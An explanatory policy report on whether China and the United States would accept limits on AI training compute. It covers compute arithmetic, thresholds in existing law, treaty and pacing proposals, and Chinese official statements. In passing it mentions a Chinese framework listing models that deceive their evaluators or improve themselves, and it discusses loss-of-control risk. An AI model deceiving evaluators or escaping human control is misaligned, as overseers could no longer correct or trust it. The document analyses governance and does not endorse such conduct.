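# Would China and the United States Accept Limits on AI Training Compute?

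## What a cap on training compute is

A cap on training compute is a limit on how much arithmetic a developer may use to train an AI model. Developers train a model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Over the past decade, more arithmetic has generally produced a more capable model, so supporters hope a cap would slow the growth of capability. Most companies building the most capable models are American or Chinese, so a cap would achieve little unless Washington and Beijing both accepted it, through a voluntary promise or a treaty.

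As of December 2026, no government has accepted a cap on training compute. China and the United States have agreed to smaller measures. In September they agreed to a new bilateral dialogue about AI, as The Indian Express reported in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the American account in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither agreement limits how large a model either country may train.

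Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want a cap, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that "there is not yet political will" for it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argue that AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task would plausibly cause human extinction if it arrived before anyone knew how to control it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the opposing case when he described the November understanding. He argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who believes that will see a cap mainly as a chance for China to catch up.

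### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Engineers give the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works; FLOP alone measures how much work a whole training run took. A simple product connects them:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

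Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Take 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that serves as the field's yardstick, at about 10^15 FLOP per second each and 50% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The 5 × 10^26 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs.

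A cap in FLOP limits total computation, so a developer cannot get around it by using half the chips for twice as long. A limit on the number of chips alone would allow this. Developers already train for longer to scale up their models, and Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for about a third of all scaling progress since 2018. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's throughput, as a rough rule. The same 100,000 chips could then finish the same run in about 58 days. The FLOP count would not change, but an inspector who calculated it from the number of chips and days while assuming the wrong precision would be off by a factor of two.

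Developers often don't disclose the inputs needed to calculate training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where a company discloses the size of the model and its dataset, or the hardware and the training time, Epoch AI calculates compute from those. Otherwise it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25. An outsider relying on the scores would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in European law.

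No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and the headlines in its *Our latest work* for the month to 3 December include no newer figure. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only a chip count is available. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell generation. If each ran at two and a half times the speed of an H100, at the same utilisation and for the same 116 days, the total would be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is only an illustration, because the duration and utilisation are assumed.

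### Why compute is the thing to limit

A cap applies to compute because a company has to plan, pay for and set up its compute before it trains a model. Supporters of a cap are worried about capability, and limiting that would be more direct, but a developer learns what a model can do by testing it, when the model already exists.

Compute is also hard to hide at this scale. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, the chips in the worked example cost $3.4 billion, and at roughly 1,000 watts per chip (Epoch's general figure for AI chips) they draw 100 megawatts before cooling. Epoch tracks such sites using satellite images and permit records. The supply chain is narrow too. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan; three firms make most of their fast memory; and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Algorithms and data offer no comparable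 means of control; a researcher can, for example, memorize an algorithm and take it across a border.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the one exception. They come from a separate manufacturing chain, which developed after US export controls restricted the company's access to TSMC. They made up only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but a scheme that tracked chips through TSMC's records would miss much of what China makes for itself.

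A more basic weakness is that compute is only a proxy for capability. "Training compute" normally means the final run that produces a model and excludes the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more compute in total when experiments are included. A cap set at the size of GPT-4.5's final run would not have stopped GPT-5. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms would keep raising capability under a cap, so they would also restrict some AI research, a far more intrusive demand on a government than counting chips.

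### Four measures that get confused

A cap on a single run forbids training any one model with more than a fixed number of FLOP. It leaves the chips in place and running. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025. At 50% utilisation, that fleet can perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under a week, so a cap at that level would prohibit training runs above it but leave nearly all of the company's computing unaffected. Smaller runs could continue in large numbers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The chips left in place also determine the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the cap would need to complete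 a forbidden run.

A cap's level matters as much as its form. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a cap set at twice the compute of the largest existing run would begin to limit new runs after about five months.

A cap on a country's total compute, set as a limit on its stock of chips or its yearly sum of operations, is much more restrictive than a cap on individual training runs. It would reach far beyond the frontier labs, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A run cap also mostly avoids the question of fairness because it can be the same for everyone, whereas it is hard to think of a national figure that both sides would consider fair. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone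 to the United States and 10% to China. An equal ceiling near China's level would therefore require the United States to switch off chips, while a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead.

A compute threshold is a level above which a developer takes on duties, such as reporting a training run to a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A developer that meets these duties may train as large a model as it likes. Thresholds are easily confused with caps because both are stated in FLOP and one scheme can contain both. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose monitoring runs above one level and banning them above a higher one.

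A restriction on use governs what people do with a finished system and does not limit its development. The November understanding on military decisions is an example. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and he was right in the sense that each could comply with it fully while training models of any size.

### The thresholds already in law

Legislators have written FLOP figures into several laws and one presidential order. None of them is a cap.

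| Rule | Level | What the developer must do | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage serious risks, report incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
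| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

The European threshold is the clearest example of how little a threshold forbids. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The Act requires extra work from their developers but does not make any of the models illegal because of their size.

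President Biden's 2023 order came closest to a federal system of compute reporting. It covered large training runs and large clusters. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, the theoretical peak of the 100,000 H100s in the worked example. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, well above the order's threshold for a single run.

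California, New York and now Illinois have since built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). California's law counts the operations used in later fine-tuning together with those in the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Any real cap would also have to specify whether fine-tuning counts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that has not passed, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

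Whether China's binding AI rules apply depends mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express, rather than on compute. A separate, non-binding Chinese framework lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves.

### Voluntary and binding commitments

A party can limit itself unilaterally. OpenAI did something like this when it slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, although it did not limit compute. A unilateral limit needs nobody else's consent, and the party that sets it can drop it whenever a rival pulls ahead.

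In a voluntary mutual commitment, each side makes the same promise on the understanding that the other does too, but the promises have no legal force. The November understanding is roughly a commitment of this kind, though it concerns how AI is used. TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A binding commitment creates an obligation in international law, normally through a treaty that each state ratifies by its own procedure. Whether a commitment is binding is separate from whether anyone can verify it. States have signed treaties with no inspectors, and two governments could in principle open their data centres to each other under a voluntary commitment.

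A cap on training compute would also have to bind private companies, because they do the frontier training in the United States. A president who promised Beijing a ceiling would still need a domestic rule that stopped OpenAI or xAI from exceeding it. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and a president can revoke an executive order. The 2023 reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. Beijing would need a new rule as well. Its regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but according to Zhao the duties fall on companies that provide such a service, and a lab could train a very large model without offering it to the public.

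## The limits that have been proposed

Of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is clearly based on a compute cap. The others would limit how capable models become, how companies divide their computing power between research and customers, or how soon one model may help to build the next. Under the mildest proposal, governments would only prepare the tools needed for a later limit.

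### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

Before MIRI proposed a treaty limit, Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues later worked out in detail the inspections, registers and voting rules that they think such a ban needs.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first report its code, its data and its compute estimate to an international technical body, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Inspectors from either country can refuse. The developer may use only training methods that the technical body has already approved. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Further training of existing models has a stricter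 limit of 10^23 FLOP, because companies have published many of these models for anyone to download and a treaty could not recall them. Using lower-precision arithmetic does not raise a developer's allowance, since the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The ceiling lies far below current practice. Set against the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4:

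10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 1/500

The limit that Scher and colleagues propose is a tenth of the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

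A rule about training runs is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if it was not in one, and enter it in a register that the country updates at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is beyond any ordinary internet line. The exemption for smaller clusters fits the ceiling on training, as a calculation at half utilisation shows:

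16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

Someone who stayed just inside the exemption would therefore need four years to reach the ceiling, while someone with 1,600 hidden H100s would need two weeks. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for existing chips rather than rely on what each country declares. They expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

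Registration does not limit how many chips a country may own. Companies would keep their data centres and, under inspection, could go on running existing models for customers. That makes the draft easier to accept, but it also leaves a short breakout time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

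The United States and China would run the agreement together as the first two members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body. Other states would join for security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure that starts with sanctions and can extend to disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

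The ban has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people give them.

The same ceiling would apply to both countries, but it would require different concessions from each. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. China would have to stop its own leading labs, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B both exceed the ceiling. It would also have to tolerate a separate arrangement for Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, modelled on the one that already lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Both governments would have to give the other's inspectors a veto over training runs on their own territory.

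### Why a fixed number loosens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. A ceiling that stays at 10^24 FLOP on paper therefore allows better models every year. After three years the factor is:

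3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a developer who obeyed the 10^24 FLOP cap could, after three years, build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the agreement began. If it fell sixfold a year, the equivalent would be 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP, more than two-fifths of the Grok 4 estimate. The 500-fold gap between the cap and Grok 4 would close in under six years at the threefold rate and in three and a half at the sixfold rate.

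Nobody knows which rate would apply. Threefold is an average, and some of the progress behind it came in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself, which equals about two years of progress at the average rate. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. The sixfold rate is an illustration, but a rate above threefold is plausible, because the estimate dates from 2024 and AI systems now do a growing part of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. A cap could also lower the rate, because some improvements help only in large training runs, and researchers under a cap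 could not try them.

One remedy is to keep lowering the ceiling. At the threefold annual rate, holding capability steady would require a ceiling of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. After a little over four years, the ceiling would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no permission. The 16-chip threshold for exempting small clusters would have to fall to less than one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong.

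Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research as well. Their draft would prohibit work that makes general-purpose models more capable but allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

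Both remedies are politically difficult. The head of the technical body could lower the ceiling alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either government could restore the old ceiling by withholding its approval. A cap becomes less restrictive over time if nobody updates it, so a government that wants a looser one only has to do nothing. A research ban would require each government to tell its scientists which questions they may not study, and then convince a rival that they had obeyed.

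### A pause at a level of capability

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan that lets development go much further before it stops. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.

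ASCII's *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) outlines one proposal, though its figures are second-hand. Under the plan, auditors would track 98.5% of chips. AI systems would quickly grow more capable in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, China and the United States would pause at models on the level of a human genius, use the time for alignment research, and then deploy such models by the million. The technology to verify all this would take one or two years to develop.

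This outline sets a limit on capability, with no ceiling in FLOP. Better algorithms do not loosen such a limit, because a model that reaches the forbidden level breaks the rule however little compute it took. But somebody has to recognise the level in time, and that difficulty led Scher and colleagues to settle for FLOP. The amount of hardware that can safely go untracked also differs between Plan A and MIRI's proposal. If 1.5% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 went missing, that would be about 26,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in less than a day. A gap of that size is acceptable under Plan A only if a genius-level model takes far more compute than 10^24 FLOP.

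The two plans also begin differently. MIRI's draft would immediately stop the leading labs in both countries. Under Plan A, the two governments would build a joint regulator while their companies kept advancing. They would then have to keep to a pause years later, when the models would be far more valuable.

### Slowing companies by dividing their compute

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Chips that are serving customers cannot be used to develop the next model, and two proposals use this trade-off to slow companies down without capping the size of training runs.

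In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who also work at the AI Futures Project, proposed rules that the US government could impose on American companies by itself. They call their ideas tentative, the result of about a week's work. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for customer inference. A looser version reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for anything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with few exceptions. The government would track how capable models were becoming and adjust the shares.

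Alternatively, companies could keep training new models but automate their research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer a ceiling on risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Their example is to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1% per month. That would be a loose limit, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

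None of these rules caps the compute used in a single training run. Five percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is 87,000 H100-equivalents, which at 50% utilisation could complete a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) in about four and a half months. That run would remain legal, but it would leave OpenAI almost no compute for experiments during that time, so the company's progress would still slow.

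Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules, asking nothing of China at first, and move to an international agreement as early as possible. They argue that the American rules would slow China anyway, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

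*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a bookkeeping procedure for tracking shares of compute. A company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the time and, for research jobs, the code and data. It converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sorts the jobs by whether they make models more capable. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability work, so a company can't use the safety benefit as an excuse to exclude it. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Dean and Larsen believe extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. In their example, pacing reduces capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

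A percentage limit also loosens as a company buys more chips. If its fleet becomes 3.3 times as large, it can do as much capability research with 20% of its chips as it once did with 66%. Better algorithms loosen the limit further. To hold the absolute amount of capability research steady, the percentage would have to keep falling, much as MIRI's technical body would have to keep lowering the FLOP ceiling.

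### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants to slow the frontier but rejects a halt. He wrote in September 2026 that pacing does not mean stopping model training or technical progress, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
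2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise make such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the steps includes a figure in FLOP. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation. One aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using the new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Lifland and colleagues' nine months is at least three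 times as long. Authorities could also block the training or release of a model that did not meet the safety standard for its level of capability. This would be a real prohibition for a company that failed the standard, but the company could lift it by improving its safeguards, whatever the size of its training run.

Amodei's terms for China are much less equal than MIRI's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against unauthorised distillation. Beijing would therefore be cooperating on safety with a rival that openly intended to keep it behind. Neither side took up the offer. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter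 writer Alberto, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that this seems to be an objection to a pause that China does not join, and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who fears only a Chinese lead could accept a verified cap on both countries. But Amodei also argues that companies can build advanced AI safely and that its benefits are too large to postpone, and someone who believes this would refuse even a verified cap.

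### Preparing without a limit

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, from which Amodei took his title, asks for less than he does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, counts more than 1,300 signatories, all from frontier AI companies. In the passage that Lifland and colleagues quote, the letter asks the US government to support international work on the technical and regulatory tools for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development. The government could do all of this without ever slowing development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories want to be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

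IFP suggests that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. It says the aim is to create "option value", so that the two countries could cooperate later if they decided to. In the same list of recommendations, IFP asks Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, so the proposal is compatible with expanding American computing power.

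The demands on Beijing shrink quickly from the strictest proposal to the mildest:

| Proposal | Cap on training compute? | Asked of the United States | Asked of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, 10^24 FLOP | Give up its lead, stop frontier training, admit inspectors | Stop training above the same ceiling, restrict research, admit inspectors |
| AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | No FLOP ceiling in the published outlines; a pause at a level of capability | Regulate frontier AI jointly with China | Regulate frontier AI jointly with the United States |
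| Lifland and colleagues | No; shares of compute, age of models or level of risk | Slow its own companies first | Nothing at first |
| Dean and Larsen | No; a share of compute | Have companies disclose and shift their compute | The same, if an international agreement adopts the method |
| Amodei | No; a wait of 60 to 90 days and safety standards | Pass a law, attempt coordination with China | Coordinate on safety while chip controls stay in place |
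| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | Support work on pacing tools | Nothing specific; the effort would be international |
| IFP | No | Use the existing dialogue | Help to write guidelines and prepare verification |

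## What China's government has said about AI limits

None of those proposals came from China's government, which has been publishing its own programme for governing AI since 2023. The programme doesn't include a ceiling on training compute, and in its main texts the government neither endorses nor rejects one. This silence may not mean much, because no negotiator appears to have proposed a ceiling to Chinese officials and asked for an answer. But they have said a good deal about fairness, development and American chip controls, and this shows which limits would contradict their stated principles.

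Most of these texts commit the state to very little. A speech by President Xi Jinping creates no legal duty, but officials below him repeat his wording closely, so it indicates what they are free to say. Initiatives and action plans are offers to other countries. China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023) reports that when Xi announced the first of them, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said it drew up blueprints for international discussion and rule-making. A spokesperson at a press briefing gives the government's position on one question on one day. Articles in state newspapers do not commit the government to anything, although their editors rarely stray far from its position.

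### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech titled *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"). He asked other countries to share technology openly, keep AI safe, respect the diversity of cultures and build a system of global governance by consensus (Xi 2026).

Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This is Beijing's standing complaint about American export controls, which Washington justifies on security grounds. Xi put the complaint in his passage on safety rather than the one on open technology, so a Chinese negotiator who follows the speech will treat chip controls as part of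 any discussion about safety.

The official English version differs from the Chinese in ways that matter for a limit on development. In Chinese, Xi said China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The English version has only "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which a reader could mistake for a policy of putting safety first. Xi then compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run hundreds of kilometres in a day, and said China wants it to run both fast and steadily.

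Near the end, Xi returned to the speed of AI development. He said that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments must judge how strict to be, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施). The Chinese sentence links these ideas by repeating 越 ("the more"). The English translators dropped this structure and wrote that governments must "constantly refine" the measures. In the original, Xi takes the pace of the technology as given and wants the safeguards to keep up. A supporter of pacing would start from the same worry but hold the technology back until the safeguards were ready.

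Taken literally, "always under human control" could still require a halt, because a developer who could not guarantee control of a more capable system would have to refrain from building it. Xi did not draw this conclusion or suggest how to test for control. The speech does not contain the Chinese word for computing power, 算力.

### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

China's government called for human control of AI before the alarms of 2026. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and its full text (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China also proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and managing them in tiers.

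The passages on fairness are more definite than those on safety. China declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and a later paragraph adds equal opportunities and equal rules. China also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A compute cap could be an equal rule if it applied to everyone, or a coercive measure if one side imposed it.

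China sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General within days. The covering note is the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In the Initiative, China supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI but suggests no powers for the institution. The text contains no deadline, no figure and no mention of computing power.

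The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, treats computing power as something to build. One of its thirteen points calls for efforts to "speed up the construction" of data centres, computing power and clean electricity around the world, and to help poorer countries in particular to use AI. Another encourages "bold experimentation" and the removal of technology barriers. A year later, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation. Its aims also include better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

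The Action Plan comes closest to limiting AI in its section on the environment, where China proposes standards for energy and water use and supports low-power chips and efficient algorithms. Such standards would reduce the electricity needed for each operation without limiting the number of operations, and developers might well perform more operations because each would cost less.

Two of the plan's less prominent proposals could still help in designing a limit. China wants a unified system of standards for computing power, and any cap in FLOP would need an agreed way of counting. It also encourages leading AI countries to build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. A government that accepted a rival's test results would be a small step closer to accepting its inspectors. But the plan presents these proposals as ways to spread AI and build trust in it, and nothing suggests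 that China was considering a limit.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁* (索, 2026), an article on the website of the state-run Global Times, reports that 29 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Those regions do not include the United States. On 17 July, Xi announced that the organisation had been established in Shanghai.

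The WAICO agreement set up an organisation for cooperation, though as an agreement signed by states it goes further than a speech. Xi described the organisation as an answer to the Global South, the poorer countries that China seeks to lead, and as a way to promote AI development and governance. In the same speech he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not mention any power to restrict what a member trains. In any case, WAICO could not host a cap that bound both China and the United States while the United States remains outside it.

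### At the Security Council and the summits

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Russian technology site CNews, relying on Politico, reported in *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) that he called for restrictions. If he had meant restrictions on development, this would be the closest China's government has come to endorsing a limit.

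The Chinese account does not support that reading. According to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published by 东南网, Fu asked countries to improve their regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to act against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He warned of an arms race only when discussing military AI, where he also wanted humans to keep the final decision. That would restrict how AI is used but not the training of large models.

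Fu also said that every country has the right to choose AI technology according to its needs and the market, and he attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He said such circles serve the attempts of certain great powers to monopolise technology and gain digital hegemony, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), which draws on the state broadcaster CCTV. Xinhua's report leaves this out.

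At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi had made the same demand to a mostly sympathetic audience in Shanghai.

| Text | Computing power | Equal rights and access | Technology barriers | Loss of control | International rules |
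|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No mention | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Against monopolies and coercive measures | Developers must keep AI under human control | Norms by consensus; talks on a UN institution |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Build more, faster | Help the Global South to obtain and use AI | Reduce and remove them | Controllable AI, risk assessment, emergency response | UN as main channel; shared technical standards |
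| Xi, July 2026 | No mention | Training and support for poorer countries | Against overstretching national security | Prompt improvement of measures against it | A framework with broad consensus, soon |
| Fu, September 2026, as reported by 东南网 | No mention | Free choice of technology; a stronger voice for developing countries | Against exclusive circles | Regulation and emergency response | UN as main channel; a framework with broad consensus |

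### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

After Amodei published his first essay on Saturday, 12 September 2026, Chinese officials had to respond to an actual proposal for slowing down. The essay also supported the chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres abroad as well. This makes the officials' answers hard to interpret, because someone who disliked the essay might have objected to the slowdown, the controls or both.

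Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance, and that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports his remarks and mentions that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called on companies to slow down. In the words Xinhua quotes, Guo neither supported nor opposed slowing down. He was apparently objecting to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, which is how the Associated Press interpreted his remarks in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026).

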